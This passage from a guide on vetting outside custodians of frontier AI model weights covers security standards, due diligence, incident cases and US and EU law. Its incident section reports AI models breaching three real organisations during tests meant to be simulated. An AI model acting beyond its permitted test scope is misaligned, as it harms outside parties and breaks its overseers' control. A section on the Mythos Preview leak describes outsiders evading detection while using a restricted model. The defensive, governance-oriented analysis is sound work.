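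The management zone is an attractive target. Most servers contain a small processor called a baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can change the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. An attacker who takes over the controller may be able to plant malicious firmware that survives reinstallation of the operating system.

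Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a shared chip's memory isn't properly cleared after a task, the next customer may be able to read what remains. They also describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma": customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the data-centre operator has to guard against malicious code from its tenants. A developer can avoid some of these risks by insisting on machines that no other customer uses.

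The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. NIST plans to address the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel separately. A custodian could therefore follow all of the draft's recommendations and still fail to keep unauthorized people out of the server room. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, though *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* predicts that the final version may be incorporated into federal procurement and private contracts, as earlier NIST publications were.

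The European standards body ETSI has published a technical specification for designers of AI computing platforms in data centres and smaller local sites, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). It covers access control, the integrity of the model and of the data used to start the system, encryption, audit, incident response and resilience. It also covers isolation between users of the same accelerator, detection of attacks through a model's queries, and a "Model BoM", or bill of materials, for each model. ETSI (2026) calls it a security baseline for platforms that train and run models. A developer can use it to question a custodian's engineers, but it has no chapter on vetting staff or guarding buildings.

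The next table combines these sources into a starting list. The evidence column matters as much as the controls, because a written policy shows only what staff are supposed to do.

| Where someone could reach the weights | What could go wrong | Control to demand | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files, including backups and checkpoints | Someone copies a file that nobody was watching | Encryption, a short list of people with access, and an inventory of every copy | The inventory, compared with storage logs |
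| Accelerator memory | The host or the next customer reads the weights | Dedicated machines, memory isolation, and clearing after each task | Attestation reports and an attempt to read leftover data |
| Management network | An attacker changes the firmware | A separate network, strong authentication, and signed firmware | Firmware measurements and the results of a staged attack |
| Gateways and transfer machines | A thief sends the weights out, or copies the model through queries | A hardware limit on outbound data, and logs of queries and answers | A test with a dummy file |
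| Drives and links between sites | Someone steals a drive or intercepts the traffic | Encryption, and two people accompanying each drive | A signed record of every handover |
| Subcustodians | A contractor has weaker security | The same controls in every subcontract | The contracts and inspection results |

Checkpoints deserve particular attention because each one is a portable copy of the unfinished model. Engineers save them during training so they can resume after a failure, and a custodian that trains a model for months may accumulate many.

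The dummy-file test is also worth doing. SP 800-53's control on preventing unauthorised transfers calls for regular tests of whether data can get out. The developer could place a harmless file the same size as the weights on the custodian's system, then hire a team to try to send it out. If the team succeeds without triggering an alarm, the custodian has failed, even if its documentation is good.

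### What security certificates show

Candidate custodians will probably answer a developer's questions with certificates. These save time, but none shows that a custodian could stop a particular class of attacker.

| Certificate or report | What it shows | What the developer should check |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An independent accountant examined the company's controls against a set of criteria. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period. | Whether the report covers the machines that would hold the weights, and which exceptions the accountant found |
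| ISO 27001 | An outside body found that the company has a system for managing information-security risks that meets the international standard. | Which sites the certificate covers, and which controls the company decided it did not need |
| FedRAMP | The cloud service met the US government's security requirements for federal use, which draw on SP 800-53. | Which service and impact level the authorisation covers, and whether the AI cluster is part of that service |

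Security audits often don't cover the systems that will hold the weights. A cloud company may have a clean SOC 2 report for its ordinary storage service but plan to keep the weights in a new cluster that the auditor never examined. A developer should ask for the full report, because a logo on a website doesn't show which systems the audit covered.

Even if a custodian's certificate covers the right machines, it may not address the relevant risks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and SP 800-53, and concluded that none was designed for AI training. It found them effective in the settings they were made for, and recommended building on SP 800-53 instead of starting from scratch.

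The gaps it found mostly concern how AI clusters work. Conventional security focuses on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but in a training cluster huge volumes of data move between machines, often too fast for ordinary monitoring tools. An intruder who takes over the management network can spread across the whole cluster. Existing standards also don't adequately cover the protection of checkpoints, and they rarely require protection against electromagnetic eavesdropping outside classified settings. Buyers have little influence over hardware security because few companies make the chips. When something looks wrong, operators may hesitate to stop a training run because the lost computing time is expensive.

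The foundation limited its analysis to single-owner, single-tenant data centres that train frontier models. An outside custodian with many customers has all of these problems, plus the risks of sharing. The foundation also found no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering, so a developer should define these terms in the contract. Otherwise, a custodian whose incident policy mentions only customer data might not report that a checkpoint was copied.

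### What developers promise about their own weights

A developer's public safety policy can also set a minimum security standard for its custodians, since it would make little sense to promise strong security and then store the weights with a company that does not provide it. But these promises can be hard to apply to a partner's data centre.

Anthropic says the original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy used "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help create biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, including protections against the theft of weights. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which do not correspond to RAND's levels.

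Outside custody makes a security standard's exclusions for insiders more important, because the custodian's staff become insiders too. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the threats its ASL-3 Security Standard covers. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. A model could therefore meet Anthropic's standard while remaining vulnerable to a skilled employee acting alone.

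Anthropic later rewrote the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, says that Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. It also says that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and that Anthropic refers to RAND's SL4. This recommendation is weaker than a promise that Anthropic, or Amazon on its behalf, will meet SL4. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8, 2026 has separate chapters for industry-wide recommendations and for Anthropic's own safety roadmap and risk reports.

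The risk reports may be more useful to a regulator than the policy. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed model weight security among its protections for ASL-3 models, alongside classifiers, monitoring and access controls. The current policy provides for external review of these reports. A regulator could ask the reviewers to look at Amazon's data centres as well as Anthropic's systems.

Gekker and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. This requirement is easier to apply to a custodian than a general promise of strong security, because the developer can check for confidential computing before releasing a key.

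To work for custodians, a security promise would need to specify the model, the attackers and the machines it covers. For example, a developer could promise to keep a model only on systems that meet SL3, "including systems operated by cloud providers and their contractors", and to withdraw the keys within a day if a system no longer qualifies. If a policy refers only to "our systems", a regulator should ask whether that includes rented ones.

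### Models that need more protection than anyone offers

The obvious objection to requiring SL5 is that no commercial custodian can provide it. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, acknowledges that current best practice at frontier AI organisations falls short of SL5, and expects that, on the present path, developers will probably automate AI research before they achieve it. Models may therefore need SL5 protection before it exists.

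The developer should keep SL5 as the requirement and admit that nobody meets it. SL5 describes attackers who may try to steal the weights, and lowering the requirement to what custodians can sell would not make those attackers weaker. The developer can then decide whether to go ahead anyway and how to reduce the risk.

The developer probably doesn't meet SL5 either, so keeping the weights in-house isn't necessarily safer. An outside custodian can reduce the risk of theft if it replaces a less secure site, but adding a custodian while keeping the old copy always increases the risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of theft over a year is 10 per cent at the developer and 5 per cent at a cloud company. If only the cloud company holds a copy, the chance of theft is 5 per cent. If both hold one and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 14.5 per cent.

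A developer can also limit how it uses such a model. It could confine the model to internal research on a disconnected network, keep it at a single site, answer queries from a few approved customers without giving them the weights, or delay a release until a suitable site is ready. A government laboratory may have better guards and staff vetting than a cloud company, but a classified network does not automatically meet SL5, so the laboratory should have to provide the same evidence as any other custodian.

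Developers should start the slow work before the model exists. The SL5 Task Force wants them to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings and chips are already in place. A developer that expects to need SL5 in 2029 should be talking to custodians and chip makers now, even if it hopes never to activate it.

If the developer still hands over a model that needs more protection than the custodian can give, a senior executive should sign a statement of which attackers the arrangement will not stop and when the company will review it. Developers may argue that a rival will go ahead if they wait. That could be a reason to accept more risk, but a custodian at SL3 would still not provide SL5 protection.

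## Checking a candidate before it is chosen

Once the developer has set a security standard, it has to check whether a candidate meets it and whether the company is a bad choice for any other reason. Buyers call these checks due diligence. The developer should finish them before committing to a custodian, and keep the evidence so that its board or a regulator can later see why it trusted the company with the weights.

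There is no established procedure for due diligence on custodians of model weights, but banks have long had to check the outside companies that handle their payments and customer records. The obvious model is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued in June 2023. The guidance applies to AI developers only by analogy, and it does not have the force of law even for banks, though examiners do review how banks manage their suppliers.

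### A procedure borrowed from banking

The guidance covers five stages of a relationship: planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, monitoring, and termination. Adapted to weights, the first two would work roughly like this:

1. Before talking to candidates, the developer writes down which model it will hand over, in what form, which attackers the custodian must stop, and how it would move the work elsewhere if the arrangement failed.
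2. It decides how thorough the checks must be. The regulators want the deepest checks for "critical activities", which include those that could expose a bank to significant risk if the supplier fails. Holding a readable copy of a frontier model would always belong in this group.
3. It gathers evidence on each criterion, with help from engineers, lawyers and outside specialists.
4. It records what it could not find out, then looks for other evidence, adds controls or considers another candidate.
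5. Senior people approve the choice. In a bank, this may be the board of directors.

Developers will probably need the fourth step often. The regulators accept that a candidate may have a short history, refuse site visits or withhold documents. For example, a large cloud company might not let one customer inspect the system that manages its encryption keys. If the developer sends the weights anyway, it should record in writing what it didn't see and who accepted the risk.

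The regulators also warn that past experience with a company does not replace checking whether it can do the specific job. Developers could easily make this mistake with cloud companies they have used for years. A decade of reliable web hosting is little evidence that a company can protect model weights from a state's intelligence agency.

Banks may work together to vet a supplier, within the limits of antitrust law, as long as each bank considers what the results mean for its own use of that supplier. The same approach would suit AI developers, because only a few companies can host frontier models. Otherwise, several developers would inspect the same buildings separately, and more outsiders would learn how the site works with each inspection.

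For more detailed questions, a developer can use MITRE's *System of Trust Body of Knowledge* (2025), a voluntary catalogue from a US non-profit that does research for the government. It lists 701 risk factors in 243 categories and suggests 1,363 measures, covering the supplier, its products and its services. Many of the measures are questions answerable from records. To assess foreign influence, for instance, MITRE asks whether more than half of a company's contractual obligations are in "countries of concern", or between a quarter and half, or any at all.

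Only some of the 1,363 measures are worth applying to a custodian. The categories on ownership and control, links to foreign intelligence services, vulnerable staff, subcontractors' security, and physical and remote access to infrastructure are much more useful than measures of inventory turnover or packaging integrity, which have little to do with weights.

### What to ask

The following table adapts the banking guidance and MITRE's catalogue to weights.

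| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Can its security stop the attackers named in the standard? | A test on the machines that would hold the weights | It offers a certificate for other systems and forbids testing |
| Who owns and finances it? | Shareholdings traced to real people; loan agreements | An owner nobody will name; a lender that can seize the machines |
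| Does it compete with the developer? | Its products and investments; a list of which teams can reach the developer's machines | The same administrators serve its own model team |
| Which governments can compel it? | The countries where it has owners, staff and machines, with legal advice on each | It has no procedure for challenging or reporting an order |
| Who can reach the weights? | Every privileged account, the person behind it and the date of that person's last background check | Shared accounts; nobody knows how many people have access |
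| Who are its subcustodians? | All contractors and their own contractors, with what each can reach | The list stops at the companies it pays directly |
| What has gone wrong before? | Incident reports, court records and conversations with former customers | Customers learned of a breach from the press |
| Can it stay in business and pay for damage? | Audited accounts; the full insurance policy | One customer provides most of its revenue; the policy excludes cyberattacks |
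| Can it return or destroy the weights? | A rehearsal with a dummy file, including the backups | It cannot list the existing copies |

A candidate may have a good explanation for a sign of trouble, so the developer should ask for one and check it before rejecting the company.

### How far to trust the evidence

A candidate's answers are worth more when someone else has tried to prove them wrong. From weakest to strongest, the usual kinds of evidence are:

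1. **The candidate's own description**, such as a completed questionnaire. It costs nothing to write and may be out of date.
2. **Internal documents**, such as policies and access lists. They show what the company intends, and sometimes what it did.
3. **Certificates and auditors' reports**, whose limits depend mainly on which systems the auditor examined.
4. **Tests by a firm the candidate hired.** The testers really tried to break in, but the candidate chose the target and may have left out the awkward parts.
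5. **Adversarial tests by the developer**, or by a team it hires, on the machines that will hold the weights. The candidate's guards and security staff should not know the date.

An audit can combine strong and weak evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), which are voluntary, tell an auditor to check a company's audit policy by examining documents and confirming that someone reviews them at least once a year. For software deployment, the auditor tests whether the company's interfaces enforce authentication. Well-written documents could be enough to pass the policy check, but the company passes the interface test only if authentication works. The developer should ask the auditor which findings came from reading documents and which came from testing.

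The developer should send the testers in before the weights arrive, so that a successful attack can't expose them. It should test again after the candidate has fixed the problems. A company that fails the first test and passes the second has shown that it can repair its defences, which the developer will need it to do again.

Even the strongest test can only reveal weaknesses, not prove that none remain, and no private team has the resources of a leading state. At SL4 and SL5, the developer must therefore also examine the design, for example by checking whether the hardware physically limits how much data can leave.

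### Owners and rivals

The bank regulators want to know a supplier's beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own it, even if other names appear on the share register. They also suggest checking whether any owner is under US sanctions. The developer should also look at the lenders of any company that would hold its weights. If a cloud company has borrowed against its servers and stops paying, the lender may be able to take the machines while the weights are still on them.

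Ownership can also make a custodian a rival. Amazon's machines run Claude, and TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* describes Amazon as both a major investor in Anthropic and a competitor in AI. Amazon's investment gives it a reason to protect Anthropic's weights, but as a competitor it could benefit from knowing what is in them.

In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a possible way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and Amazon reported it to the US Commerce Department. Amazon's chief executive also raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which cites Fortune. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic said Amazon's warning appeared to have triggered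 the order, and it disputed how serious the flaw was, according to a news report posted by US Representative Liccardo's office.

Amazon may have acted responsibly. IBTimes UK's account suggests that Amazon's researchers found the flaw by prompting the model, which requires no access to the weights, so the episode is not evidence that Amazon misused its custody. But the warning also led a competitor's newest product to go offline, and outsiders cannot tell whether commercial interest influenced Amazon. A developer that chooses a rival as custodian should expect this uncertainty in every dispute.

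A rival that hosts the weights can also see, without reading them, how many machines the developer uses, when demand rises and when a new model arrives. It can favour its own products when chips are scarce, as Anthropic warned its investors. Confidential computing makes it harder for the rival to read the weights, but doesn't address these other problems.

If the candidate promises to keep its model team away from the machines that will hold the developer's weights, the developer should test the promise. It could ask to use an ordinary account from that team and try to reach the machines. It should also find out who manages the model team and who manages the team running the machines, because a shared manager could ask for access later.

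Rejecting every rival would leave few candidates, since the largest cloud companies also sell their own models. A specialist cloud company that sells no models avoids this conflict of interest but may have weaker finances or less experience defending against state attackers. A developer could reasonably let a rival hold encrypted weights without the keys, but it should be much more reluctant to give a rival a readable copy.

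### Governments that can give orders

A government could order a custodian to hand over the weights, let officials use the model, or shut it down. The June 2026 order was of the last kind, although the government addressed it to the developer. TechSpot says the order was the first US use of export controls on an AI model and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it could not check the nationality of so many users, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that some US partners kept access to a preview version.

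TechSpot reports that the order also cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees. A custodian could face the same problem if foreign engineers look after its servers. The developer should ask each candidate whether it could lock out some of its administrators within an hour or two and still keep the weights safe. A custodian that depends on one foreign specialist to run its key-management system would have to either disobey such an order or leave the system unattended.

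The banking guidance is less helpful here because it focuses mainly on where a supplier operates. It does not count the US subsidiary of a foreign company as "foreign-based", because US law governs the subsidiary's operations. This may be good enough for payment processing, but a foreign government that wants a model's weights could pressure the parent company, which can replace the subsidiary's managers. A developer should list the countries that have power over the owners, the staff and the machines, and assume that any of them might use that power.

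Some orders also forbid the recipient from telling anyone. The candidate can't promise to tell the developer about such an order, but it can explain which countries issue them and how it would challenge one. If the developer controls the decryption keys from another country, a custodian that received an order could hand over only an encrypted file.

### The people with access

The bank regulators suggest asking whether a supplier periodically runs background checks on key staff, and on contractors who may have access to its systems. For weights, job titles are a poor guide to which staff are key, because a junior technician who can update the servers' firmware may be more dangerous than a vice-president with no login. The developer should start with the accounts that could access the weights, then find out who uses them and what checks those people have passed.

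The number of people with access matters as well as how trustworthy they are. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing that access in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 per cent with 200 people and about 2 per cent with 20. The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, but a candidate that cuts its access list from 200 people to 20 probably protects the weights more than one that buys better background checks for all 200.

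The count should also include subcustodians. The regulators recommend examining how a supplier chooses and oversees its contractors, where they are, and whether it depends too heavily on one of them. The developer should ask for the names of the companies that store backups, repair machines and manage logins, then check the answers directly with a few of them. If a contractor says it uses a firm that isn't on the candidate's list, the candidate doesn't know who can access the weights.

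### What past incidents reveal

Every large technology company has had security incidents, and a candidate that reports none may have failed to detect them. The developer should check what caused each incident, how long it lasted, who discovered it, and whether it happened again.

A case from July 2026 shows why the cause matters. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that were meant to be simulated. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a configuration error involving Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left a route to the internet open. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem.

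Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four such tests in total. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same outside partner built all four. This suggests that Anthropic should first look for a flaw in how that partner set up its tests, before attributing the mistakes to the difficulty of the field.

These incidents concerned test environments, not custody of weights, and Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The incidents shouldn't automatically disqualify Irregular from other work. But Irregular sells security assessments to AI developers, so the case shows that a company's security expertise doesn't remove the need to inspect the setup. Anthropic has since promised more rigorous checks on infrastructure that outside testing partners run.

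### The Mythos Preview case

In April 2026, people outside Anthropic reportedly gained access to one of its most restricted models, Claude Mythos Preview, through a vendor. Anthropic had announced the model on April 7 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave 12 launch partners, including itself, and about 40 other organisations access to the model for defensive use. This account comes from The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

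On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. The Next Web adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

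According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments. Anthropic had not detected any breach outside that environment or any compromise of its own systems. The statement did not confirm Bloomberg's account of who got in or how.

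The rest of the story therefore depends on Bloomberg's source. SiliconANGLE (2026) summarises the claim that the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor evaluating Anthropic's models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* has a longer extract. According to the source, this person had permission to use Anthropic models through the contractor's work, and the group guessed Mythos's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The group avoided cybersecurity prompts and tried tasks such as building simple websites, hoping that Anthropic would not notice. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Bloomberg did not name the contractor.

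The address format had come from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps developers train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mercor's attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool from another supplier, and that Meta then paused its contracts with Mercor. If these reports are right, a weakness in LiteLLM helped outsiders find a model in a different supplier's environment. A developer that checked only the companies it paid directly might have missed that weakness.

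Two days after Bloomberg's report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told him that thousands of people at the partner companies had probably been able to use Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Lindner also said that China must already have access, but his only evidence was how easily the group got in. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

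The reports describe people using Mythos, not stealing its weights. The vendor may never have held the weights, in which case it wasn't a custodian. But a custodian with equally weak account controls could lose a weight file in the same way, and closing the accounts wouldn't get the copy back.

A simple test of privileged access might have revealed the problem. Before the launch, Anthropic could have logged in with an ordinary contractor's account and tried to open models that the contractor had no reason to use, including by guessing their addresses. If this had given access to Mythos, Anthropic would have known that the only barrier was an address the contractor hadn't been told. A certificate or a background check would probably not have revealed this, because the account was genuine and its owner may have had a clean record.

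The test would have to cover both companies. The Next Web attributes the incident to a gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's, but Anthropic has not said which company set the account's permissions. If Anthropic set them too broadly, even a perfect inspection of the vendor would have missed the problem. Checking past incidents could also have helped. After the Mercor breach exposed the address format, a developer should have assumed that outsiders could find any new model whose address used that format.

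### Finances, insurance and what money cannot repair

A custodian that is short of money may dismiss guards, delay repairs or go bankrupt. The bank regulators recommend reading its audited accounts, and MITRE provides warning signs. One is a quick ratio below 0.9 over the past year, meaning the company's cash and similar assets cover less than 90 per cent of the debts due soon. Others are a bankruptcy within the past five years and a value below 1.8 for the Altman Z-score, which combines several accounting ratios to estimate the risk of bankruptcy.

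A young cloud company that has borrowed heavily to buy chips could fail some of these tests and still protect weights well. The developer can accept such a company more easily if the developer holds the encryption keys and has another site ready. It should worry more if the custodian holds a readable copy, because a bankruptcy could leave the developer negotiating with creditors over machines that contain its model.

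The regulators also recommend checking a supplier's insurance, and whether its liability limits are in proportion to the bank's possible losses. Compensation repairs less of the damage when a model is stolen. A $5 million payment largely makes up for a payment company's $5 million mistake, but a thief who copies a model that cost $200 million to train still has it after the developer receives $200 million. People harmed by the model's misuse may receive nothing, since the payment goes to the developer.

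Insurance is still useful for fires, broken equipment and the cost of investigating an incident, and a custodian that must pay for its mistakes has a reason to avoid them. But a developer should never accept weaker security in return for a larger policy. Due diligence matters more for weights than for payments because compensation can make up for much less of the harm.

Banks also expect a supplier to return or destroy their data when a relationship ends. For weights, destruction is what matters.

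To test whether a candidate can delete every copy of the weights, the developer could give it a dummy file the size of the model and leave it there for a month so that it enters the backups. The developer would then ask the candidate to delete the file and send inspectors to search the backups, replaced drives and subcustodians' systems. If the candidate misses a copy of a harmless file, it would probably miss a copy of the weights too. A clean result shows that the candidate can delete everything, but the candidate might still keep a valuable file on purpose. If the weights are encrypted, the developer can destroy the only keys instead of relying on deletion, provided that nobody at the custodian has ever been able to copy them.

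### Why a good average is not enough

A developer with several candidates may want to score each one and choose the one with the highest total. In this invented example, the developer scores each candidate out of 10 on five criteria and weights the criteria by importance.

| Criterion | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 40% | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Ownership | 20% | 2 | 7 | 9 |
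| Staff | 15% | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Subcustodians | 15% | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Continuity | 10% | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| **Weighted total** | **100%** | **7.3** | **7.0** | **7.8** |

Candidate C ranks first and B last. But C has the weakest security, and A may have an owner who wants the weights. If the developer requires scores of at least 7 for security and 5 for ownership, C and A fail and only B remains.

The average hides these weaknesses because a strength in one area offsets a weakness in another, even though an attacker can still exploit the weak area. C's excellent staff checks won't stop an outsider who breaks through its network, and A's strong network won't stop an owner who can order an administrator to copy the file.

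Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because no weight for security would put B in first place. C scores 6 for security and 9 for everything else, so B overtakes it only if security counts for more than two-thirds of the total. A has the best security, so if the other weights keep their proportions, its total is by then above 8 and ahead of B.

The developer should set its minimum scores before it sees the candidates' scores, or it will be tempted to lower them for a cheap or familiar candidate. It would probably want minimums for staff and subcustodians too. Average scores are still useful for comparing the candidates that pass, since those differ more in cost, speed or convenience than in the safety of the weights.

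Scores should also depend on how good the evidence is. A developer could cap a security score at 4 if it rests on the candidate's own description and at 6 if it rests on certificates, and allow 7 or more only after an adversarial test. A candidate then couldn't meet the security minimum with an impressive questionnaire alone. The exact caps are a matter of judgement, and small differences in scores may mean little, since two inspectors could give the same building a 6 and a 7.

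If no candidate passes, the developer should not hand over the weights on those terms. It can keep them, send only encrypted weights and assess the candidates again for that arrangement, or give a promising candidate time to improve. C needs one more point for security. If it fixed the weakness and scored 7 in a second test, it would meet both minimums with a total of 8.2, well ahead of B. A would find it harder to pass because it would probably need a new owner.

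## Legal duties in choosing, and the case for a safest-available rule

The developer in the last example chose its own minimum scores, and the law mostly leaves that choice to developers. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that deal with the security of model weights, but none sets out how to choose an outside custodian. Older rules about hiring contractors fill part of the gap, though nobody wrote them with AI in mind.

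None of this law requires a developer to pick the safest available custodian. Such a duty would be new for AI, although safety rules for oil rigs and coal mines come close to it.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is in force. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

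The act does not define "unreleased". It could mean the weights of a model that the public cannot use yet, or any weights the developer has not published, including those behind a paid service such as Claude. The broader reading fits the wording better, because "unreleased" describes the weights, not the model. It also makes more sense, since a thief gains just as much from stealing the weights of a model already on sale. Developers should plan for the broader reading.

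SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "storage" of a model. Although the law does not mention cloud companies or other custodians, a developer would struggle to argue that rented storage falls outside its framework.

The developer also decides how much security to promise. It could comply with California's *SB 53* by publishing a framework that requires only SL2 from custodians and meeting that standard. If it promises SL3 but sends the weights to an SL2 company, it breaks the law. *SB 53* allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The developer pays even if the custodian caused the failure. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, or to write promises too vague to break.

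The reporting rule has a bigger gap, because theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied a model from a cloud company and had not yet used it, the developer would probably not have to report the theft. The developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's injury requirement and its phrase about unreleased weights. It is stricter in requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents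 within 72 hours, and in raising penalties to $3 million after the first violation.

The amendments also removed a useful requirement for "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state could have argued that a badly chosen custodian made a developer's protections unreasonable. Under the amended act, its main argument would be that the developer broke its own framework.

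A company that only hosts other developers' models is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amazon also trains its own models, so it may be a frontier developer for those. But the act requires a framework for a developer's own frontier models, so hosting Claude probably adds nothing to Amazon's duties under the act.

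The RAISE Act lets a developer argue that someone else, such as a custodian, was responsible for a harm. That argument would not obviously excuse a developer that had broken its own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, but the act leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

In both states, giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it, so a developer can hand weights to an evaluator without publishing the transparency report required at launch. Both states also exclude lawful activity of the federal government from what counts as a catastrophic risk. This could exclude harm from a government laboratory's use of its copy of a model, but a theft from the laboratory would not be a lawful federal activity.

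### The European Union

EU law goes further by requiring actual protection as well as a published description of it. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the provider (roughly what this guide calls a developer) of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

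A model's physical infrastructure under Article 55 naturally includes the machines it runs on, whoever owns them, though the article does not mention custodians. Anthropic would therefore have to answer to the EU for the security of Claude on Amazon's machines. The European Commission's *Recital 115* supports this reading. It covers accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft over the model's whole life, and suggests securing weights and servers and controlling physical access. A recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty alone. Under the AI Act, providers can face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

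The act does not define "adequate". Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Commission says signatories can show compliance by following the code, though according to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

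The code never names outside hosts, but several of its measures would be hard to carry out without controlling them. A signatory agrees to:

- keep a secure registry of every device and location where the weights are stored, which would include a custodian's backups
- encrypt the weights in storage and transport with at least 256-bit security, and use confidential computing "as appropriate"
- run background checks on employees and contractors who might reasonably obtain access to the weights
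- restrict physical access to data centres and inspect them regularly for unauthorised people and devices
- check at least every six months which people and software have permission to reach the weights.

A signatory can replace these measures with others that achieve the same goals, but it must justify the change to the EU's AI Office. The signatory also chooses which attackers its security should stop, though the code requires it to consider insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others it expects given what the model can do. Developers of frontier models should expect states to be among these attackers.

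The code is clearer than the American acts about which weights it covers. Its security commitment applies until the weights are available for public download or the signatory has securely deleted them, so it would still apply if a forgotten copy remained on a custodian's backup drive. A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one. Under the code, signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

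| Text and status | Which weights | Outside holders | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California: law in force | "Unreleased" weights of frontier models | Not named | The developer, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York: law from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Not named; companies that only host are outside the act | The developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
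| Article 55, EU: law in force | Models with systemic risk | Not named, but the duty includes physical infrastructure | The provider, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary | Weights that are neither public nor deleted, unless a better open model exists | Not named, but the registry and background checks would reach them | The signatory, through Article 55 |

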